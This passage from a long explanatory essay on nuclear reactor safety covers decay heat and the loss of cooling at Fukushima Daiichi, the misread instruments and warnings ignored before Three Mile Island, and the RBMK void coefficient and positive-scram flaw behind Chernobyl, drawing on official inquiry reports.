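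Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the government, wanted the causes understood well enough for designers to quantify every relevant influence. The plants reduced the noise before anyone understood the causes that well.

### Missing facts, missing calculations and margin

Hanford's designers knew the relevant laws of physics, but they did not know how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons, and they could find out only by measuring it. At EBR-I the relevant physics was familiar, but the combined effect of heat, metal and neutrons was hard to predict. The leading explanations for Phénix and for neutron noise also involve hard-to-predict interactions between familiar effects, although nobody can rule out a missing fact while the cause is in doubt.

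When a model lacks a fact, physicists can find it quickly once its effect appears. At Hanford, the effect was large and repeatable, and the timing of the decay led them to the isotope. Finding a missing calculation may take much longer, because many combinations of familiar parts could produce the same signal. At Phénix, the events lasted moments, happened only four times and left little to measure.

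The premise that people fully understand reactors is therefore too strong if it refers to whole plants. Hanford, EBR-I and Phénix are weaker evidence against it because they were early or unusual reactors, but the reactors with neutron noise were large commercial plants of the most common type, with decades of operating experience behind them.

Incomplete understanding did not usually lead to loss of control, mainly because the reactors had margin. DuPont's extra channels compensated for an effect its engineers did not know about. The protection system at Phénix shut the reactor down when the reading fell, whatever the cause. Operators of plants with neutron noise could lower the power. At EBR-I the experimenters had deliberately used up most of their margin, and what remained depended on one person understanding an instruction correctly.

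But a margin protects against surprises in only one direction. Extra fuel kept the B Reactor running because xenon lowered the reactivity. If the unknown effect had raised it, the same fuel would have made the reactor harder to control. The builders of the Chicago pile guarded against that opposite error by keeping the excess reactivity very small, but a pile built that way could not have overcome xenon at high power. A designer who relies on margin to cover unknown effects still has to know which way the error is likely to go, or provide for both with spare fuel and enough control rods to offset it.

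## Heat that continues after shutdown: Fukushima

Spare reactivity and strong control rods protect against unexpected changes in the chain reaction, but they have no effect on decay heat. Operators cannot stop radioactive decay, so they have to remove the heat as fast as the fuel produces it. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the chain reactions stopped as designed, but three cores melted because the staff could not get enough water to the fuel.

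### How much heat remains

Used fuel contains many radioactive isotopes with very different half-lives. The short-lived ones disappear first, so the heat from the mixture falls quickly at the start and then more and more slowly. The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximation in 1948. It treats the heat from a single fission as falling in proportion to t^−1.2, where t is the time since that fission. Adding up all the fissions during a reactor's run gives

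P = 0.0622 P₀ [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The first term is the heat from a reactor that had been running forever, and the second subtracts the heat that would have come from fissions before the actual start. The first term halves each time t grows 32-fold. The formula works from about ten seconds to a hundred days after shutdown. Some versions use 0.066 as the constant, which makes the heat 6% higher.

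Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. If it had been running for a year, the formula gives

after one hour: 0.0622 × 1,380 × (0.194 − 0.032) ≈ 14 MW

after one day: 0.0622 × 1,380 × (0.103 − 0.032) ≈ 6 MW

Boiling away a kilogram of water already at its boiling point takes about 1.5 megajoules at the reactor's working pressure of 70 bar and about 2.26 megajoules at atmospheric pressure.

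| Time after shutdown | Decay heat | Water boiled off at 70 bar | Water boiled off at atmospheric pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 35 MW | 23 kg/s | 16 kg/s |
| 1 hour | 14 MW | 9 kg/s | 6 kg/s |
| 1 day | 6 MW | 4 kg/s | 2.7 kg/s |
| 1 week | 3.3 MW | 2.2 kg/s | 1.5 kg/s |
| 1 month | 1.8 MW | 1.2 kg/s | 0.8 kg/s |

After the first hour, a fire engine could supply this much water, but the supply has to start soon and continue for weeks. Between the first and third hours after shutdown, Unit 1's decay heat could boil away about 57 tonnes of water at 70 bar.

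### Earthquake, tsunami and blackout

The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the agency's Director General, gives a chronology. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March. Units 1, 2 and 3, all boiling-water reactors, were running, and Units 4, 5 and 6 were shut down for maintenance. Sensors detected the shaking and triggered a scram in the three running reactors. The earthquake also cut every power line to the site, and the emergency diesel generators started automatically. The agency found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety features.

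The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls, built for 5.5 metres, held it back. The second came ten minutes after that and reached 14 to 15 metres. It wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators, then flooded generators and electrical equipment on the lower floors. Three of the site's 13 generators were air-cooled and did not need the pumps. The water apparently did not damage these three, but it ruined the basement switchgear for two of them. Only the one at Unit 6 kept supplying power.

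Units 1 to 5 had now lost all alternating current (AC), which drives the large pumps. Batteries supply direct current (DC) for instruments, controls and some valves, and the flood disabled them in Units 1, 2 and 4 within about 15 minutes. The staff could no longer read the water level or pressure in Units 1 and 2. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) describes operators reading their emergency procedures by flashlight, though these were written for working instruments and control panels.

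### What the crew of Unit 1 believed

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor passed through tubes in a tank of cold water, condensed and ran back to the reactor by gravity. The system had two such loops, whose tanks held enough water for eight hours. After the scram, the loops cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators stopped both to avoid straining the vessel, then switched one on and off as their procedures required. The operators had just closed one of that loop's valves when the power failed.

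A safety circuit probably closed the others. The circuit shuts all four valves in the loop if a condenser pipe breaks or if the circuit itself loses power. The two valves outside the containment, the strong vessel around the reactor, ran on batteries, and the two inside ran on AC. Each took 20 to 30 seconds to close. According to the National Research Council, the circuit apparently lost power while there was still enough AC to drive the inner valves most of the way shut. After that, nobody could open the inner valves from the control room or reach them by hand. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also concludes that the valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on.

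The operators did not know this, and the on-site emergency centre directing the response found out even later. The table compares what they believed with the fuel's likely condition, based on later simulations and IAEA estimates.

| Time on 11 March | Control room | Emergency centre | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:37 | Operators lose their indicators and at first assume the condenser is working | Staff cannot tell | Under water |
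| 18:18 | Some indicator lamps come back. Operators open the two outer valves, notice steam and infer that the condenser is working | Staff hear that it is working | Top exposed |
| 18:25 | Operators close one valve again | Nobody tells the staff | Top exposed |
| 18:30 | Operators are convinced it is not working | Staff still believe it is | Top exposed |
| 21:19 | A gauge shows water 20 cm above the fuel | The reading supports the staff's belief | Damaged |
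| 23:50 | Operators are about to plan how to release pressure from the containment | Staff understand that the condenser is not working | Probably through the bottom of the vessel |

The National Research Council calls the reason for closing the valve at 18:25 unclear, but *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser* (2011), by the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), gives two reasons. The steam had stopped, so the operators suspected that the inner valves were shut. They also feared that the tank was losing its water, and they had no line ready to refill it. At 21:30, with a fire pump available for refilling, they reopened the valve and saw steam again.

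When TEPCO inspected the tank in October, it was 65% full instead of the normal 80%. The company concluded that the inner valves had stayed partly open and that the condenser had done a little cooling after the tsunami. By simple proportion, the missing water was less than an hour's worth of the eight-hour supply.

The operators lacked some understanding as well as instruments. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Government Investigation Committee Releases Interim Report* quotes the committee's finding that nobody at the plant had long experience running the condenser. Operators had passed on by word of mouth what little they knew, and the committee judged their training ineffective. An operator who knew how the safety circuit worked would have had good reason to suspect at 15:37 that the condenser had stopped.

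### Could better knowledge have saved Unit 1?

Without the condenser, the operators needed to pump water into the reactor. A steam-driven emergency pump could not start without DC power. The fire pumps could inject water only at pressures below about 8 bar, and at 20:07 the reactor was still near 70 bar. To lower the pressure, the operators had to open relief valves, which needed battery power and compressed air. They asked the emergency centre for batteries, but the person who took the request did not realise it was urgent, and the centre did not act on it for several hours.

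If the operators had known at 15:37 that the condenser was not working, they would have had only a small chance of saving the core. At Unit 3, staff later took almost three hours to collect and connect car batteries. Preparing a water line to Unit 1 through the fire-protection pipes took more than three hours. If everybody had started immediately, they might have finished both jobs by about seven in the evening, shortly before the fuel probably began to suffer damage. But opening the relief valves would have driven out much of the remaining water as steam, and the diesel fire pump was out of order by 01:48.

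The pressure in the reactor eventually fell without any action by the operators, most likely because the core had melted through the vessel, according to the IAEA. A fire engine began injecting water at about 04:00 on 12 March by the IAEA's account, or at 05:46 by the National Research Council's. At first the engine carried one tonne at a time and had to drive back to a tank to refill. By then, one tonne could absorb only about six minutes of decay heat, even if all the water reached the fuel.

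Steam and hydrogen were also raising the pressure inside the containment. At around midnight, the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations to vent it. The vent valves normally worked by remote control, so workers had to study drawings to find out which ones they could open by hand. They went into a dark building in pairs, and high radiation forced two of the three teams to turn back. Venting took 14½ hours to achieve.

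The hydrogen came from a reaction between steam and the fuel's hot metal cladding. Some of it leaked into the reactor building and exploded at 15:36 on 12 March. The explosion damaged a temporary power supply and a seawater line that workers had connected minutes earlier.

### Units 2 and 3

Unit 2 lost AC and battery power too, but its operators had started a steam-driven cooling pump just before the power failed. The valves stayed open, and the pump ran for about 68 hours with nobody able to control it. The staff could not tell it was running, so they thought at first that Unit 2 was in more danger than Unit 1. At 21:01 on the first evening, they warned the government that Unit 2's fuel would be exposed at about 21:40. The Prime Minister then ordered people within 3 km to leave. The order was justified because Unit 1's fuel was in danger, rather than Unit 2's.

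The emergency centre confirmed early the next morning that Unit 2's pump was working. On the morning of 14 March, an explosion at Unit 3 damaged hoses and fire engines and disabled the line the staff had prepared for venting Unit 2. Unit 2's pump stopped later that day, and the staff then struggled to lower the reactor's pressure.

Unit 3's batteries lasted about two days, which let the operators read their instruments and control the cooling. They switched off other equipment to save power. One steam-driven pump ran for about 20 hours and a second for 14. Early on 13 March the operators stopped the second pump because they feared it would break and release radioactive steam. They planned to lower the pressure and use a fire pump instead. Their colleagues in the emergency centre knew of the plan but had not told Yoshida. The operators then could not open the relief valves or restart the steam-driven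 pump. The National Research Council criticises them for stopping it before the replacement was in place.

The IAEA estimates these times, in hours after the tsunami:

| Unit | Installed cooling ended | Core damage or melting began | Radioactive release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4–5 | First signs at 12, large release at 23 |
| 3 | 35 | 43 | Large releases from 47 |
| 2 | 68 | 76 | From 89 |

The fuel in Units 2 and 3 lasted about eight hours without adequate cooling, compared with four or five in Unit 1, probably in part because their decay heat had fallen. These times are uncertain. The National Research Council thinks Unit 3's core was probably damaged by 09:25 on 13 March, about 42 hours after the tsunami.

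Because instruments were missing, the staff also worried about a danger that did not exist. When Unit 4's building exploded on 15 March, they suspected that the pool storing its used fuel had boiled dry. Crews later dropped water from helicopters onto Unit 3's pool and sprayed water into both units' pools. Inspections eventually showed that the water in both pools had always covered the fuel. The hydrogen that exploded in Unit 4 had come from Unit 3 through shared ventilation pipes.

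### Reactors that survived

Units 5 and 6 had fuel in their reactors, but they had been shut down for some time, so they produced less heat. Workers ran a cable from Unit 6's surviving generator to Unit 5, using equipment prepared for such an emergency. Both reactors reached a safe, cold condition on 20 March.

At Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant on the same coast, water also got into one of the units. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* reports that workers replaced a power cable and that helicopters brought in new motors for the seawater pumps. All four reactors at Daini shut down safely.

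Operators at these reactors relied on the same physics as those at Units 1 to 3. Their situations differed mainly in how much electricity they had, how much heat they had to remove and how badly the flood had damaged their equipment. Their success supports the view that Units 1 to 3 melted mainly because operators lacked the means to cool them, although the tsunami hit some sites harder than others.

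### What people knew about the tsunami risk

The physics of decay heat had been familiar for decades, but the tsunami risk was less well understood. The original design assumed a maximum water level of 3.1 metres, based on the 1960 tsunami from Chile. In 2009 TEPCO raised its estimate to 6.1 metres and lifted some pump motors. Both figures relied heavily on historical records, which showed no large earthquake directly offshore.

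Between 2007 and 2009 TEPCO also tried a different model, from a government earthquake research body, which assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima. It gave a wave of around 15 metres, enough to flood the main buildings and about as high as the 2011 tsunami. TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the model. The review was still under way when the tsunami struck, and neither TEPCO nor the regulator had taken interim precautions.

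There had been other warnings about flooding. In 1991 a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, and some of it entered a room with emergency power equipment. In 1999 a storm flooded parts of the Le Blayais plant in France. Yet TEPCO left flooding out of its risk studies, and in its accident plans it assumed that AC power would soon return and batteries would always be available.

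### Natural disaster or man-made disaster?

In July 2012 a commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the accident man-made and said it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented" (quoted in Banks, *The Fukushima accident*). According to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012), the commission found that regulators and TEPCO's managers had deliberately postponed decisions. It blamed the system of organisation and regulation more than the competence of any individual.

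TEPCO had argued in December 2011 that the tsunami was far larger than anything predicted. The National reports that the company's own inquiry almost entirely cleared it of blame. *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* (2012), from the industry news service World Nuclear News, reported the commission's criticisms but noted that the earthquake and tsunami were the direct cause.

The size of the natural event counts in TEPCO's favour. Japanese scientists had not thought a magnitude 9 earthquake credible off Fukushima, and the 15-metre figure came from a model whose suitability was still under review. But TEPCO could have moved some batteries to higher ground or made a few rooms watertight without settling that question. The leak in 1991 had already shown that water could reach the emergency power equipment. The commission's view that people could have prevented the accident is therefore more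 persuasive than TEPCO's defence.

Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, went further and called the disaster "made in Japan". The IAEA's head gives this some support in World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano* (2015), saying that Japan was unprepared because it considered its plants safe. But the IAEA also says that planning for an accident at only one reactor at a time was typical international practice. *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), by INPO, the American industry's own safety institute, likewise found that the wider industry had been unprepared.

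### Changes after the accident

Japan set up a new regulator in 2012. Its rules, in force since 2013, require operators to reassess earthquake and tsunami hazards, protect plants against internal flooding, make power supplies more reliable and prepare for severe accidents. Other countries reported similar upgrades to the IAEA in 2014, including extra ways to cope with a long loss of power and cooling.

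In March 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of AC power at all the reactors on a site at once. The industry bought portable pumps and generators and set up two depots that can send more.

Portable equipment makes a plant less dependent on any one room staying dry, but it is not enough. The IAEA also calls for instruments that keep working in severe accidents and for simple, reliable ways to lower a reactor's pressure. On the first evening at Unit 1, a portable low-pressure pump could not have pushed water into the reactor until somebody opened the relief valves.

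## What operators can see: Three Mile Island

Unlike the crew of Fukushima's Unit 1, the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 had electricity, working emergency pumps and plenty of water. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they turned the pumps down, which damaged the core.

### 28 March 1979

Three Mile Island Unit 2, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a pressurised-water reactor supplied by Babcock & Wilcox and run by the utility Metropolitan Edison. At 36 seconds past four in the morning, with the reactor at 97% power, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators began to stop. The likely cause was water that had leaked into the air lines controlling some valves in the feedwater system. The same leak had occurred at least twice before.

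Without feedwater, the steam generators removed less heat from the water in the primary system. The water warmed and expanded, and its pressure rose from about 149 to 155 bar. A relief valve opened, as designed, and let steam and water escape to a drain tank. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor scrammed. The pressure fell, and the relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open.

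| Time since the first pump stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 45 s | The steam generators boil dry, because two valves in the emergency feedwater lines are shut |
| 2 min | Pressure drops sharply, and emergency pumps automatically start injecting about 3,800 litres a minute |
| 4½ min | An operator stops one emergency pump and cuts the other to under 380 litres a minute |
| 5½ min | Water in the reactor starts to boil |
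| 8 min | An operator finds the two shut feedwater valves and opens them |
| 1 h 13 min to 1 h 40 min | Operators stop the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking violently |
| About 2¼ h | The water is below the top of the core |
| 2 h 22 min | Operators close a backup valve, called the block valve, and the leak stops |
| 3 h 20 min | Operators turn the emergency pumps up again, but only for 18 minutes |

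In the first 100 minutes the primary system lost about 120,000 litres of coolant, more than a third of its contents. The loss averaged 1,200 litres a minute, and the emergency pumps had been supplying three times as much. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the relief valve stuck open.

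### The valve light

A light in the control room stayed on while the relief valve's opening mechanism had electric power. When the pressure fell, the control system cut the power and the light went out. The valve was supposed to close at that point, so the operators took the dark light to mean that it had closed. But the light depended only on the command to the valve, not on the valve's position.

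Metropolitan Edison had installed this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light could not show that the valve was stuck open. The company's quality assurance programme also did not cover the valve, because federal rules required such checks only for equipment classed as "safety-related".

The operators could have detected the leak in other ways. A sensor measured the temperature of the drain pipe below the valve, and one emergency procedure listed 200 °F (93 °C) as a sign of an open valve. The recorded temperature reached 285 °F (141 °C). But the pipe had been hot for weeks because one of the valves above it leaked slightly. Another procedure required operators to close the block valve at 130 °F (54 °C), but they had left it open even though the pipe was well above that temperature. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered seeing about 230 °F during the accident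 and thought the pipe was still cooling after the valve's brief opening.

Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm indicated high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building. Later, someone in another building telephoned to report more than six feet of water in the sump. Operator Edward Frederick confirmed the figure on the computer. He did not know where the water was coming from and recommended switching off the sump pumps to avoid sending possibly radioactive water outside the containment building.

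### The rising water level

The NRC explains that the reactor vessel had no gauge for the water over the core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. Operators relied instead on the water level in the pressuriser, a tall tank connected to the primary system by a pipe. The tank holds water with steam above it. Heaters raise the system's pressure by boiling some of the water, and a spray of cooler water lowers the pressure by condensing some of the steam.

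Normally the pressuriser is the only part of the primary system that contains steam. Everything else is full of liquid, so if the system loses water, the level in the pressuriser falls. This makes the level a good measure of how much water the system holds, but only while no steam forms anywhere else.

On the morning of the accident, the water level in the pressuriser rose for several reasons. At first, operators were adding water faster than it escaped. After the steam generators boiled dry, the reactor's cooling water warmed and expanded. Then the pressure fell so far that water began to boil in the reactor, and the steam pushed liquid up into the pressuriser.

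A little steam can hide a large loss. At 90 bar, a kilogram of water takes up about 1.4 litres as liquid and about 20.5 litres as steam. Suppose that the system loses 10 kg of water and another kilogram boils in the reactor:

space freed by the lost water: 10 × 1.4 ≈ 14 litres

extra space taken up by the steam: 20.5 − 1.4 ≈ 19 litres

The steam takes up 5 litres more space than the leak has freed, so it pushes about 5 litres of water into the pressuriser. The water level there rises even though the system holds 10 kg less water.

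Frederick cut back the emergency pumps because he took the rising level to mean that they were overfilling the system. His training had taught him to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water. Liquid water hardly compresses, so without the steam cushion a small change in temperature or volume causes a large change in pressure, which can damage pipes and valves. The rule is sound for a reactor without a leak, but this one was losing water, and the rule led the operators to add less and even to begin draining some out.

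The main coolant pumps began to shake shortly after five o'clock because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators feared damage to the pumps or the pipes, so they switched the pumps off, as they had been trained to do. Until then, the flow of mixed steam and water had been carrying heat out of the core. Once it stopped, the steam and water separated, and decay heat boiled away the water around the fuel.

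### Pressure and temperature together

Whether water boils depends on its pressure as well as its temperature. For water at 305 °C, a realistic temperature for such a reactor, the margin before boiling shrinks as the pressure falls:

| Pressure | Boiling point | Margin for water at 305 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 150 bar | 342 °C | 37 °C |
| 120 bar | 325 °C | 20 °C |
| 100 bar | 311 °C | 6 °C |
| 92 bar | 305 °C | none |

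Neither a pressure of 92 bar nor a temperature of 305 °C is alarming by itself. Together they mean that the water is about to turn to steam, a condition engineers call saturation, and that the pressuriser level reading is no longer reliable.

The control room displayed the water's temperature and pressure, but the Kemeny Commission found that no instrument combined them to show that the water was turning to steam. An operator would have needed a reason to suspect boiling, and would then have had to read both gauges, look up the boiling point (the saturation temperature) at that pressure and compare it with the actual temperature. The operators knew roughly what saturation was, but nobody had trained them specifically in its dangers.

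The presence of steam was observable in the control theory sense, since anyone could work it out from the readings. The amount of water left in the vessel was much harder to work out, because pressure and temperature show that water is boiling but not how much has been lost. The operators did not need that figure to choose correctly, because falling pressure and boiling in the reactor were reason enough to keep the emergency pumps running.

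### A hundred alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," one of them, Craig Faust, told the commission. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales because they weren't designed to track the course of an accident.

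Even on ordinary days, the operators could learn little from the alarms. According to the Kemeny Commission, a shift supervisor testified that at least 52 had always been lit. A maintenance tag on the panel covered a light for one of the two shut emergency feedwater valves, and nobody knows why the operators missed the light for the other. The eight minutes without emergency feedwater did not significantly affect the outcome, but the operators had to think about a second problem while the first was getting worse.

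While designing the plant, the engineering firm Burns and Roe recognised that there might be too many alarms, but it never resolved the problem. It also never systematically checked how well the control room would serve in a serious accident. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility did nothing.

### How the leak ended and what it had done

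Around six o'clock, managers discussed the plant in a conference call. Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the site, remembered asking whether the block valve was shut and soon hearing that it was. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but he also said that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. It is unclear who prompted the decision, but nobody seems to have closed the valve after diagnosing the leak from the instruments.

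Closing the valve stopped the loss but did not replace the missing water, and almost an hour passed before the operators turned the emergency pumps up. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been uncovered. As at Fukushima, the hot cladding produced hydrogen. Some of it burned or exploded in the containment building that afternoon and raised the pressure there by about two bar, but the building held. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped to the environment, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the primary system.

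Experts took years to learn what had happened to the fuel. In its October 1979 report, the Kemeny Commission estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. It thought some fuel might have melted, but warned that nobody would be certain of the damage until workers recovered the core. When workers lowered cameras into the vessel in the 1980s and began removing the fuel, they found about half of the core had melted.

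### Davis-Besse and the unheeded warnings

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. There too, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they trusted the level. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, so it produced much less decay heat than the one at Three Mile Island, and the incident had no serious consequences.

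Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated. A senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer saw that the operators had been lucky, and wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power the same event might well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He strongly urged the company to send operators clear instructions about the emergency pumps. The company had sent no new instructions by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island, 13 months later.

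Others had also noticed the problem. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to act wrongly in such an event. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply and never told the utilities that used its reactors. It also had not told them that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times.

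A notice might still have reached the operators too late. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants. A report could take several months to reach the training department, and several more could pass before anyone there read it. The department held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants. The Kemeny Commission still judged that heeding the engineer's warning could have prevented the accident.

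The engineers who wrote these warnings understood the system well. They knew how the whole plant would behave after a small leak and how a trained operator would probably misread it. The operators lacked this understanding and also didn't know the reactor's state, and each gap made the other worse. Knowing that the level could rise during a leak would have given them a reason to check the temperature against the pressure. A direct display of boiling might have made them doubt the level even without that knowledge.

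### Was it operator error?

The Kemeny Commission agreed with other investigations that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept their view that operator error was the fundamental cause. It blamed the utility, its suppliers and the NRC for poor training, confusing procedures, a control room unsuited to accidents and lessons that never reached the operators. Given those deficiencies, it was convinced that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

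Davis-Besse is strong evidence for the commission's view. Crews at both plants saw the level rise and the pressure fall, and both reduced the emergency cooling. Their mistake probably came from something they had in common, such as their training and instruments, rather than from carelessness on one night shift. More senior people did little better. George Kunder, the technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, later said he had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low.

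It counts against the Three Mile Island operators that they left the block valve open for over two hours, despite the warning signs of a hot drain pipe and a flooded sump, when the crew at Davis-Besse had closed theirs within about 20 minutes. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong a word for what happened that morning. It is more plausible that such an accident was inevitable across all such plants over many years. The Reactor Safety Study, a large government-sponsored calculation of accident risks from the mid-1970s, had found small leaks much more likely than the large pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. The commission noted that, by the study's figures, an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

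The commission's conclusion also depends on correctable deficiencies. It thought a few fairly inexpensive changes to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He attributed the accident to the system's complexity, which better management could not remove.

The NRC commissioned its own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, which reported in January 1980. It too considered management a more serious problem than hardware. It calculated that if the block valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes, a substantial part of the fuel would have begun to melt. The core was later found to be half-melted, so the inquiry had underestimated the damage even with months to study the records.

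### Remedies

The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) proposed changes to several fundamental aspects of safety policy. To give operators better information, the NRC's *Task I.D* required utilities to review their control room designs and install a console that shows the most important safety readings in one place.

The NRC also required plants to display the actual position of relief valves and to install a meter showing how close the coolant is to boiling. The meter continuously does the subtraction in the table above, so an operator no longer has to suspect boiling before checking for it.

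Emergency procedures changed too. The old ones were organised by event, so operators had to identify the kind of accident before they could choose a procedure. At Three Mile Island they never identified the leak, so they never followed the procedure for one. The new symptom-based procedures start from readings, such as how close the coolant is to boiling, and give steps for restoring cooling whatever the cause. Crews now practise them on simulators that reproduce their own control rooms. The American industry founded its safety institute, INPO, in 1979 to spread operating experience between plants.

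It is hard to measure how much each remedy helped, because plants adopted them together and serious accidents are rare. The original test was nearly repeated at Davis-Besse in June 1985, when the plant lost all feedwater and its relief valve again failed to close. This time an operator promptly shut the block valve, and the core was unharmed. The new safety console played no part in this because it was out of order.

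The sharing of experience improved less reliably. LaSalle's procedures, for example, never included the designer's 1984 advice on stopped pumps. Better displays still need electricity and sensors that work in an accident, both of which Fukushima's Unit 1 lacked.

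## Knowledge that did not reach the control room: Chernobyl

At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the button that drives all the control rods into the core. Within about ten seconds fuel channels were bursting, and the reactor exploded. The crew did not know that pressing this button could make the reaction grow, although engineers elsewhere in the Soviet Union had known it for more than two years.

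The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, examined the accident twice. Its 1986 report, INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that August. Its revision, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992, INSAG-7), includes two Soviet reports from 1991. A commission under N. A. Shteynberg wrote one for the Soviet safety regulator. A working group under A. A. Abagyan, which included the directors of the institutes responsible for the RBMK's design and physics, wrote the other.

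### Steam that adds reactivity

Steam usually adds reactivity in an RBMK, but the size of the effect, and even its sign, depends on what else is in the core. Operators load fresh fuel with about 240 fixed absorbers to offset its excess reactivity. In that condition, losing all the coolant would lower reactivity by about 2β, where β is the delayed-neutron fraction. Operators remove the absorbers as the fuel burns. In steady operation, losing all the coolant would add 4β to 5β, and 1β is enough to make a reactor prompt critical.

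The design documents gave a negative void coefficient for both conditions. In the designers' calculation, reactivity rose by up to 2β as the water became less dense, then fell, and was negative once the channels held only steam. The designers concluded that a reactor would shut itself down if it lost its coolant, so they did not study how to shut one down after a leak.

Measurements contradicted them early on. At Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK, tests that began in 1973 showed the void effect rising from −0.22β with 211 absorbers in the core to +5.1β with 32. Measurements at two Chernobyl units gave almost the same figures. The Shteynberg commission found that the designers, the plants and the regulator all failed to take the discrepancy seriously enough. It partly blamed poor Soviet computing, since three-dimensional models suitable for an RBMK became available only shortly before the accident.

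All these measurements came from reactors running above half power. Nobody had measured or calculated the effect at lower power, where it is more dangerous. At the pressure in an RBMK's channels, steam takes up about 20 times as much space as the same mass of water. If steam and water move at the same speed, then

from 0% to 1% steam by mass: bubbles go from 0% to about 17% of the volume

from 14% to 15% steam by mass: bubbles go from about 76.7% to 78.1% of the volume

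At full power the coolant leaves the core with about 14% steam, so a little extra heat hardly changes the volume of the bubbles. At low power the same heat can change it twelve times as much. Near full power, hotter fuel slowed the reaction more than extra steam sped it up, so the overall power coefficient was negative. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, operators used the coefficient measured near full power in their everyday work. They had no figure for it at low power, where it was positive.

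### A shutdown that begins by adding reactivity

Most of an RBMK's 211 control rods enter from above. A 4.5-metre graphite displacer hangs below the absorbing part of each. When an operator pulls the absorber out, the graphite takes the place of water that would otherwise absorb neutrons, so the rod has a stronger effect. But the core is 7 metres high, and when a rod was fully out, its displacer sat in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

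When such a rod started down, the absorber entered at the top while the graphite pushed water out at the bottom. The absorber lowered reactivity in the upper part of the core, but the graphite raised it in the lower part because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The rods travelled at 0.4 metres per second, so they took about three seconds to push out the lower column of water. Full insertion took 18 seconds, compared with about two for the safety rods of the Chicago pile. If many rods started from the top and the power was distributed unfavourably, a scram at first added reactivity to the core as a whole. Engineers call this a "positive scram".

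Physicists measured the positive scram effect in late 1983 while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and also during the startup of Chernobyl Unit 4. That December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the RBMK's physics, warned that a scram after a drop to half power might add reactivity, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief design institute told all RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and require the others to be at least half a metre inside the core.

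The plant had received at least a letter about the problem, but the restriction never entered the crew's operating instructions, and the designers did not change the rods. The IAEA's advisory group found that people apparently believed the conditions that would cause the problem would never arise.

Operators had probably seen the effect without recognising it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that alarms for high and fast-rising power had sometimes sounded just after a scram. The staff could not explain the alarms and assumed they were false, and the power recorder was too slow to show a surge. In a 1987 report, V. P. Volkov, a reactor safety specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, criticised the power ministry for paying too little attention to such signals.

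### A margin with two hidden functions

The operating reactivity margin is the absorption that the control rods provide at a given moment, expressed as a number of standard rods. When operators withdraw rods to compensate for xenon, the margin falls.

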